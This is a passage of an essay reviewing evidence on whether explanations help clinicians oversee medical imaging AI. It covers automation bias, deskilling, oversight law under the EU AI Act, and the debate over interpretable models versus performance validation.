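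One of the measures of deference has the same problem. It counts participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two cases that the AI got wrong would miss both about 78% of the time, and so look deferential on these cases. By this measure, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The order could have caused the increase, but the measure doesn't distinguish physicians who followed the AI from those who couldn't diagnose the disease.

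On the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that experience offers some protection against its mistakes. This fits the view in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that deference depends on the user and the task. The paper also concludes that nearly all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

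### What an explanation adds to a plain prediction

The physicians in Xu's experiment improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation, which is true of the averages. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that explanations reduced the improvement, and it provides no evidence that they increased it.

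A heat map added almost nothing to neurosurgeons' accuracy in an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, and the last increase was not significant. A better map might have helped more, since SmoothGrad had located disease no better than a fixed average outline in the tests by Arun and colleagues. Still, the experiment was one of only eight studies, 15.7% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

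The results in dermatology are somewhat more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that names the skin features supporting its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms. The explanations did not make the 116 clinicians more accurate than they were with the plain AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, which reports a later experiment with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 points over a plain AI system.

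This is evidence that a detailed explanation can help specialists, but the effect is small, less than half an image per dermatologist. It is an average over correct and incorrect AI outputs, and as the invented example shows, such an average can rise even if the dermatologists catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI system that did well in the laboratory and badly on hospital images. In their study, 94 student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, each looked for fractures and other abnormalities in three examinations of the arm or hand. They first saw a heat map meant to show which parts of the image the AI had used, and then the AI's diagnosis, which was correct for only 12 of the 21 examinations in the set. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was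 wrong or when students were looking at abnormal images. The heat map therefore did not make the AI's wrong feedback useful, but everyone saw it before the diagnosis, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have reacted to a wrong diagnosis alone.

### Learning the model's reasons or being shown where to look

The clearest benefit of an explanation comes from an experiment in which the explanation could not have revealed anything about a model. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was always correct. Some of the X-rays carried marks showing where the disease was, which served as the explanation. The researchers told the physicians that the advice came from an AI system in some cases and from an experienced radiologist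 in others.

In the six analysable cases, the marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 points. Radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which could be due to chance. A smaller benefit would make sense because radiologists already know where to look.

When physicians believed that the advice came from a radiologist, the marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3. When they believed that it came from an AI system, the figures in the statistical model imply a factor of only about 1.3. The difference was not significant, but it does not suggest that the physicians benefited from learning how an AI system reasons. More likely, they benefited from being shown the right place to look.

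Similarly, three radiologists drew the boxes in the 2022 experiment with 220 physicians to imitate what a good AI system might produce. The boxes' advantage over the comparison images therefore also shows the value of accurate pointing. A manufacturer could cite both experiments as evidence that marks on an X-ray help doctors who are not radiologists, if its own marks are about as accurate as an expert's. Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays are often less accurate than that. Neither experiment is evidence that doctors benefit from seeing what the model used.

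One way to separate these effects is to give clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for software that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the patient's features and their contributions to the dose without telling the doctors, so the explanation no longer matched the recommendation. If doctors do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, they cannot be relying on the content. Researchers could test a pneumothorax detector in a similar way by showing the detector's real flag alongside maps from a network with scrambled parameters. The chest X-ray experiments described here had no such control, although the ratings by Kayser's radiologists do show that the content of an explanation affected people's decisions.

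An explanation can help clinicians catch errors if it makes checking easier. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output took less effort than accepting it blindly. A small box around a supposed lung edge probably meets this condition, because a radiologist can look inside the box and reject the flag if there is no edge. A heatmap that highlights half the chest does not narrow the search much.

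Even a precise box helps clinicians catch only the errors that are visible inside it. If the AI misses a pneumothorax, there is no box to check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, explanations that pointed to individual lesions let radiologists verify the lesions, but not the logic the system used to assign a cancer stage. Similarly, checking the lung edge would not reveal that a detector had relied on a chest drain.

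### Trust, confidence and speed

Many studies measure whether explanations make clinicians trust an AI system more. Of the seven imaging studies in the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. More trust is useful if clinicians were ignoring good advice, but it doesn't help them catch errors and may make them less likely to look for any.

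People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. In Kayser's experiment, text was the most popular kind of explanation but led to the most mistakes when the AI was wrong. Participants ranked heat maps last, even below no explanation. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate.

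In the first of the dermatology experiments, clinicians' trust in the AI was only very weakly related to how much its reasons overlapped with their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a correlation of 0.087 for cases where the clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis. If overlap has so little effect on trust, a mismatch in reasons is unlikely to be a strong warning to clinicians that the AI is wrong.

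With written explanations, however, the physicians in Xu's experiment were better at judging when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI. This could prevent harm even if the explanation does not improve the diagnosis, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague. The physicians could not ask anyone during the experiment, so it did not test whether they would.

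Explanations also take time to read. Kayser and colleagues measured an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Showing both would therefore add about 12 minutes per 100 X-rays. The extra time might be worthwhile if doctors caught more errors, but saving time is not always a good sign either. In the experiment with boxes and comparison images, physicians spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, and they adopted it faster whether it was right or wrong. They did not report more confidence in their diagnoses, so asking about confidence in a questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

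### How far the results apply to hospitals

All of these experiments took place outside normal patient care, many of them online. The physicians in Xu's study had to diagnose a skin disease from one photograph, without examining the patient or knowing her age. In a hospital, a doctor who doubts a flag can look at an earlier X-ray, listen to the patient's chest or order a CT scan, which should make errors easier to catch. But hospital doctors are often tired and in a hurry, whereas Kayser's participants took enforced breaks and could double their pay by doing well.

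The AI systems also made far more errors than a manufacturer would normally accept. The error rate was 25% in the experiment with boxes, 30% in Kayser's and 43% in Rainey's. Researchers have a good reason to include so many errors, because a clinician who reads 20 X-rays with a 95% accurate AI system would see only one error on average. But people who notice frequent errors tend to become suspicious, and Rainey's participants reported less trust in the AI by the end. A radiologist who has just seen 50 correct flags may well be less alert when checking the next one, so the experiments could overestimate how many errors clinicians would catch in practice.

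A lower error rate also makes it harder to tell from average accuracy that explanations have weakened oversight. If the AI in the invented example were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 10%, the same behaviour would raise final accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 2.2, even though the explanations would still cause clinicians to miss a larger share of its errors.

Like the study by Gaube and colleagues, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. The improvement in its title therefore comes entirely from cases in which following the AI was right.

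None of the experiments followed patients to see whether explanations affected their health. The experiments were also short, so clinicians had little time to learn what a device's explanations look like when it is wrong. After several months with the same pneumothorax detector, a radiologist might learn to distrust a flag when the colours on the explanation map sit low in the chest. But she would need to be told which flags had been wrong, and the next software update might change the maps.

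## Under what conditions can a clinician oversee an AI system at all?

A clinician can correct a wrong output only if she can find out that it is wrong and has the power to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. For a radiologist checking a pneumothorax detector, these translate into roughly five practical needs, and an explanation helps little with most of them.

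| What the radiologist needs | What an explanation can contribute |
|---|---|
| Independent information about the patient | Nothing, because it comes from the same model and the same image |
| The skill to judge that information | Little, although accurate marks can help non-specialists |
| Time | Some, if it narrows the search, but reading it also takes time |
| Authority to override | At most a reason to cite for her decision |
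| Feedback on past errors | Nothing until somebody finds out which outputs were wrong |

Independent information is the hardest to replace. A radiologist checking an AI system's output for pneumothorax has her own reading of the X-ray, and often earlier images and the patient's symptoms. But if a device estimates the risk of a heart attack from a photograph of the retina, a doctor can't read that risk off the photograph herself. She therefore can't recognise a wrong estimate by looking, with or without an explanation. At best, she can compare the estimate with a conventional risk score.

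The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. A company installs an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and its technology unit discusses Bainbridge's problem in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which is not a statement of policy. The paper lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption, because explanations may clarify routine decisions without exposing a system's limits in unusual cases. It still recommends that decisions be explainable, which is consistent if explanations are useful but not enough.

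How much the overseer needs also depends on her task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she notices that a particular output is wrong. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A radiologist can easily take over when the software crashes, but she may not notice a wrong flag when the software seems to be working.

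### How far radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

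| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, did much better than the other two groups, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The drop in accuracy is not necessarily all due to the suggestions, because some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult and the experiment had no condition without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reported.

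A smaller experiment from the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked and scored suspicious regions. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases slightly less intently with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

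The readers did not follow the tool in everything. On normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so after the tool had marked three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. (Everyone read without AI first, so practice may also have helped.)

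Giving weight to the absence of a mark is reasonable if the tool rarely misses a cancer, but this tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the final test set. An overseer is there to catch such errors, yet access to the AI's output reduced the readers' sensitivity by almost half for the cancers it missed.

### Do clinicians keep the skill to disagree?

An overseer also has to remain able to do the task herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in the bowel but used it only on some days. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma,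 a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

The finding is alarming, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

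Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics of patients and endoscopists and still found lower odds of detection in examinations without AI after its introduction (an odds ratio of 0.69). They also note that the later group included more men, in whom adenomas are more common. But detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months also seems a short time for endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If the AI did cause the decline, lower vigilance on the days without it is a more plausible explanation than forgetting.

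A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of detection skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Among experienced ones, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and was 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

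The two results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be temporary, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues suggest. This would reassure a hospital that gives up an AI tool, but a hospital that relies on one and has an unexpected software failure is closer to the Polish situation. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a modest loss, partly because some inexperienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase.

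Training with AI from the start might even help endoscopists. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on later quality measures, but they studied only six people. Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy for deskilling but did not test it. Showing an endoscopist why the AI marked a polyp gives her no practice in finding one unaided.

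### Time, authority and blame

Workload can undermine oversight even when clinicians have the skill. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reading time per mammogram was 25 seconds with no AI marks and 34 seconds with four or more. If every mammogram had four or more marks, reading 100 of them would take an extra 15 minutes. A hospital that bought the tool to save time would be tempted not to allow for this.

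Clinicians can also have formal authority to override an AI system but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people received, and advisers could change its classifications. According to the EDPS paper, heavy workloads and poor guidance made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A hospital could discourage overrides without prohibiting them, for example by asking radiologists to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the device.

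Liability may push in the same direction. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient has a collapsed lung, there is a record of her overruling a correct warning, whereas if she accepts a false flag, she can blame the device. The EDPS paper reports that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI liability rules (*Humanwashing*, 2026), which leaves more of these disputes to product liability law and national negligence rules.

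Doctors should still bear some responsibility. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. A hospital could hold a radiologist responsible for examining the X-ray properly without blaming her for every AI error she misses. The EDPS paper similarly recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the system's design, alerts and procedures before blaming the person who was supposed to stop it.

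### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His objection to them has three steps:

1. The policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect.
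3. The requirement therefore makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safe, and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm.

The person who was supposed to prevent the harm may then take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

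For example, if an assessor asks the maker of a pneumothorax detector about collapsed lungs without a drain, the company could reply that a radiologist reviews every image. The heat map makes this reply more convincing because it appears to help her review them. If she then misses a collapsed lung, the company could say that she had both the X-ray and an explanation.

There are several replies to Green's argument. He writes about government algorithms, and many officials have nothing like the X-ray that a radiologist can read for herself. Manufacturers must also show that a medical device performs adequately before they sell it, so oversight is not the only safeguard. The second step of the argument is too strong if it means that people catch nothing, because the Nottingham readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed.

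*Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that oversight need not rest on one person judging one output. In its example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a safety officer watches for declining performance. This oversight can lead to retraining or redesign. It answers the complaint that a single clinician faces an impossible task, but only for hospitals that pay people to do the extra work.

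Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the algorithm. The evidence requirement is easy to apply to medicine, and it is close to the reading of Article 14 that requires providers to show that overseers can do their job. Democratic review is harder to apply, because notified bodies are not public forums.

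### What does a duty of awareness achieve?

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act singles out this bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will simply add a notice to the instructions. They argue that a notice isn't enough, because the same article of the Act requires oversight to be effective.

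The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which has less control over the causes than the hospital does. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital controls how many X-rays a radiologist reads, how tired she is and what training she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26, which obliges hospitals to assign competent and trained overseers, plausibly extends the duty to hospitals. If medical devices leave the main part of the Act, as the Commission has proposed, this basis for extending the duty would disappear.

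Enforcement would be difficult because a single mistaken diagnosis doesn't show automation bias. The radiologist might have made the same mistake without the AI. Proving the bias normally requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. They also point out that in many fields nobody knows the right answer, although this is less of a problem with a collapsed lung, which a later scan can often confirm.

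Stronger warnings could also make clinicians override the AI too often. In the invented example of 1,000 X-rays, clinicians without explanations caught 40 errors and wrongly overrode 45 correct outputs. If a warning raised these numbers to 50 and 60, clinicians would catch ten more errors but wrongly override 15 more correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred this kind of mistake because it leaves the decision with a person.

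Training may reduce automation bias more than a warning does. The EDPS paper cites research on industrial process control in which experiencing system failures during training reduced this bias. Dratsch's radiologists had the opposite preparation, because they first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with such findings. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for bias as a possible gold standard but doubt that standards bodies will require it.

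### Measures that need no explanation

The simplest way to preserve independent information is for the radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the AI's. In the Nottingham experiment, a radiologist who did this would on average have recorded 71 of every 100 cancers that the AI missed, before its failure to mark them could influence her. She might still change her mind afterwards, so a hospital could require a second opinion before she withdraws a finding. The record would also show how often she changed a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Laux and Ruschemeier say such repeated evidence is needed to prove automation bias.

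The EDPS paper recommends considering having clinicians read the case before they see the AI's answer, but gives no figure for the benefit. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's answer first appeared more deferential, but flaws in the experiment's measure make this only weak support. Reading first also takes time, and it is impossible with software that sorts the queue. For example, if suspected pneumothoraces appear at the top of the list, their position reveals the AI's output before the radiologist opens the image.

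Showing uncertainty takes less work. Dratsch and the EDPS both recommend it, but Dratsch's experiment did not test it. The Nottingham tool displayed a score for each region it marked, which could explain why readers rejected more false marks. The scores did not prevent the loss of sensitivity, because the tool displayed nothing for regions that scored below 10 out of 100. A score also helps only if it reflects the real chance of error. For example, a network that relies on chest drains may assign high confidence to a normal result for an X-ray without a drain, even when that result is wrong.

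Alternatively, the software could abstain when an image is too different from its training images, and leave the radiologist to read it unaided. This requires only a handover, and she sees no AI output that could bias her. But the EDPS paper warns against assuming that systems will detect when they are beyond their limits, and it reports no trial of abstention in medical imaging. Abstention would not reliably solve the drain problem either, since an early collapsed lung without a drain can look much like a healthy lung on an X-ray. Abstention also leaves clinicians with the unusual cases, for which they most need skills that routine AI use may have weakened.

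Second readers help most when they work independently. If each reader has a chance $s$ of finding a cancer, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-(1-s)^2.$$

Of the cancers that the Nottingham tool missed, two readers who had both seen its output would together find about 63% ($s = 0.39$). One reader without the AI found 71%, and two would find about 92%. These are rough figures from a small experiment, and the gain from a second reader would be smaller in practice because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. Still, the figures suggest that a second radiologist who looks at the same AI output gives a hospital little protection. The EDPS paper recommends independent parallel assessments for some safety-critical work but gives no figures for how many errors they catch.

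Hospitals could also test clinicians' vigilance. Airport scanners sometimes insert an artificial image of a weapon into a bag and tell the operator immediately whether she noticed it. A radiology department could mix in old X-rays that the AI had misread, as long as they never entered a real patient's record. This would give clinicians feedback they usually lack. The EDPS paper describes the airport method but reports no results for it. Radiologists might also learn to recognise the test images.

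Auditing overrides is useful only if the auditors know whether the overseer or the system was right. According to an audit that the EDPS paper cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that their oversight was poor. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 X-rays wrong. A perfect overseer would override exactly those 50 and so agree with the system 95% of the time. Someone who overrode 50 X-rays at random would have the same agreement rate but catch only two or three of the errors.

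Auditors also have to examine cases in which the radiologist and the AI agreed, because these include the collapsed lungs that both missed. Random sampling would find few of these. If a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and both miss a collapsed lung in 40 of them, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Searching for patients whose later scans showed a collapsed lung would be more efficient, though it finds errors only after they may have done harm. Once the auditors had enough missed cases, they could check how many of the patients had a chest drain. The radiologist working with Oakden-Rayner found the shortcut in roughly this way, which requires no access to the model.

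## Should regulators require explanations, interpretable models or only proof of performance?

Some researchers think regulators should ask only for evidence of performance, such as an audit of missed cases, which measures what a device gets wrong without explaining how the device works. Others want regulators to favour models that people can follow, and a third group defends post-hoc explanations for particular uses.

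### Performance first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People want medical AI to be explainable because they expect explanations to earn clinicians' trust, show how the system decides and reduce bias.
2. Current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients.
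3. Rigorous validation, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, serves the same goals more directly.
4. So explainability should not be a requirement for clinical use.

The second premise fits most of the experiments with heat maps. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation can be worse than none. A post-hoc explanation may not give the real reasons for a model's output, so the doctor may gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the model works. Such explanations can also mislead accident investigators. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

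Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients offsets the loss of accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out to answer his argument.

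The comparison with drugs is a good answer to the claim that doctors may never use what they can't explain, but it is less helpful for deciding how to regulate AI. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients or a software update. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because somebody has to control the ways the machines can fail.

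The third premise is the more doubtful one, because validation usually reports averages. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, and a detector finds 95% of those cases but only 60% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 88%. A second hospital with the same mix of patients would also measure 88%, so external validation would seem to confirm that the device works. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) argue more generally, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, that a shortcut may work just as well in new hospitals, so good results there don't prove that the model relies on signs of disease.

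Reporting results separately for patients without a drain would expose this fault immediately, without any explanation of the model's output. Oakden-Rayner, one of the three researchers who argue for validation, also led the study that found the drain problem by reviewing errors. That study is evidence that overall figures are not enough and that more careful validation can be, though somebody has to think of checking the subgroup or review the errors. Even from a perfect trial, a doctor can't learn whether the output for her patient is wrong, but heat maps have a poor record at that too.

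Current practice also falls short of the performance-first standard. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices in the US reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, usually without clinical trials. In Europe, most of the products that van Leeuwen and colleagues examined had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. If regulators stopped asking for explanations and changed nothing else, they would have neither explanations nor proof of performance.

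### Models that need no second explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks regulators should look at the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

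This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate a whole model with a simpler one, but it goes too far when applied to narrower claims. For example, the statement "The score fell by half when we painted out the drain" can be entirely true without reproducing the network.

Rudin also has a positive argument for why accurate interpretable models should exist:

1. For a finite set of data, there are often many different models with nearly the same accuracy.
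2. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simple function can approximate well.
3. So there is often an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box.

There is good evidence that interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes on data in tables. Rudin reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a program for scoring defendants that uses more than 130 factors. Software that estimates heart risk from blood pressure, age and smoking works with similar data, so a regulator could reasonably ask its manufacturer to justify using a black box.

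For images, the second premise is much less certain, because no short rule about the brightness of individual pixels describes a lung edge. Rudin accepts that interpretability has to mean something else here and describes prototype networks. During training, such a network picks out small parts of the training images as typical examples of each diagnosis. It then compares parts of a new X-ray with these prototypes and adds up the similarities:

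$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x)$$

Here $s_j(x)$ is the similarity between prototype $j$ and the best-matching part of image $x$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that prototype. The network shows the user the prototypes and the similarities it used in its prediction. If every prototype for pneumothorax shows a chest drain, the developer can see the problem before the device reads any patient's X-ray.

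However, a person can follow only this last step. The earlier layers determine what counts as similar, and they are as hard to interpret as those of any other deep network. If a part of the X-ray and the prototype both contain a drain and a lung edge, the sum doesn't show which feature made them match.

Another design first estimates named concepts, such as "lung edge visible", "no lung markings beyond the edge" and "chest drain present", and then combines them in a simple formula. The developer can give the drain a weight of zero. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the score changes, which she can't do with a heat map. But the part that estimates the concepts is still an ordinary deep network. If most training images with a visible lung edge also show a drain, it may learn to report a lung edge whenever it detects a drain. The drain would then still affect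 the score, but as a supposed lung edge. The design also requires experts to label the concepts in many images, and the formula can use only findings that somebody thought to list.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy such designs lose. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they came from, but her worked example is recognizing bird species. Babic and colleagues expect a loss of accuracy in image recognition and genetics, where the data have many dimensions. Boreiko and colleagues trained retinal networks to have clearer gradients, and those networks did lose accuracy. These findings don't establish whether a pneumothorax detector would.

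Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would be hard to enforce for imaging, since a company that has not looked for an interpretable model can truthfully say that it knows of none. The weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The maker of a pneumothorax detector would have to train, say, a prototype network on the same X-rays and publish both results. A company that put little effort into the interpretable model would make its black box look better by comparison, but competitors and academics could try to beat the published figure. The rule would also produce evidence, now missing, on how the two kinds of model compare in accuracy.

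### When a less accurate model might serve patients better

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable model could be worth choosing even if it is less accurate, because patients benefit only from what clinicians do with the output. Clinicians may ignore a system they don't understand, or misjudge when to follow it.

The formula for final accuracy from the experiments with clinicians makes this claim testable. Suppose a black box is wrong in 8% of cases, and clinicians correct 35% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. Final accuracy is then 90.2%. An interpretable model that is wrong in 10% of cases would give 89.0% if clinicians treated it the same way. To match the black box, they would have to correct 47% of its errors instead of 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show that for Hatherley and colleagues to be right, understanding the model must substantially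 improve error detection or reduce mistaken overrides.

There is some evidence against the argument that transparency improves oversight. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes a study in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when the model was a black box. Perhaps the formula gave them more to read, or made the model seem more trustworthy. The study was not about clinicians, so it does not refute the argument for medicine, but it does show that nobody should take the argument for granted.

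Hatherley and colleagues also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People show it more often when an algorithm seems opaque, which could affect whether a hospital buys a device or a doctor consults it. But in the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians followed the AI too readily, and a design that makes them more willing to accept its output could make that worse.

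### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI. They accept most of the facts behind the criticisms but not the conclusion that medicine should give up on explanations. They see no need to choose between validation and explanation, because manufacturers should always validate their devices thoroughly and can then consider separately whether a device needs explanations. They also point out that clinical trials can be slow and expensive, enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date quickly. A developer who uses explanations to discard an implausible model early may save the cost of a trial that would have failed.

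They reply that Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism of explanations for individual patients applies mostly to images. When a map highlights a kidney, a doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But each input from a patient's record has a clear meaning, so if the explanation names body mass index and glucose, the doctor can consider whether they make sense as reasons.

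This difference is real but concerns only what the inputs mean. A doctor who understands the word "glucose" still can't tell whether the glucose value had the effect given in the explanation. SHAP values are ambiguous and unstable for named features too.

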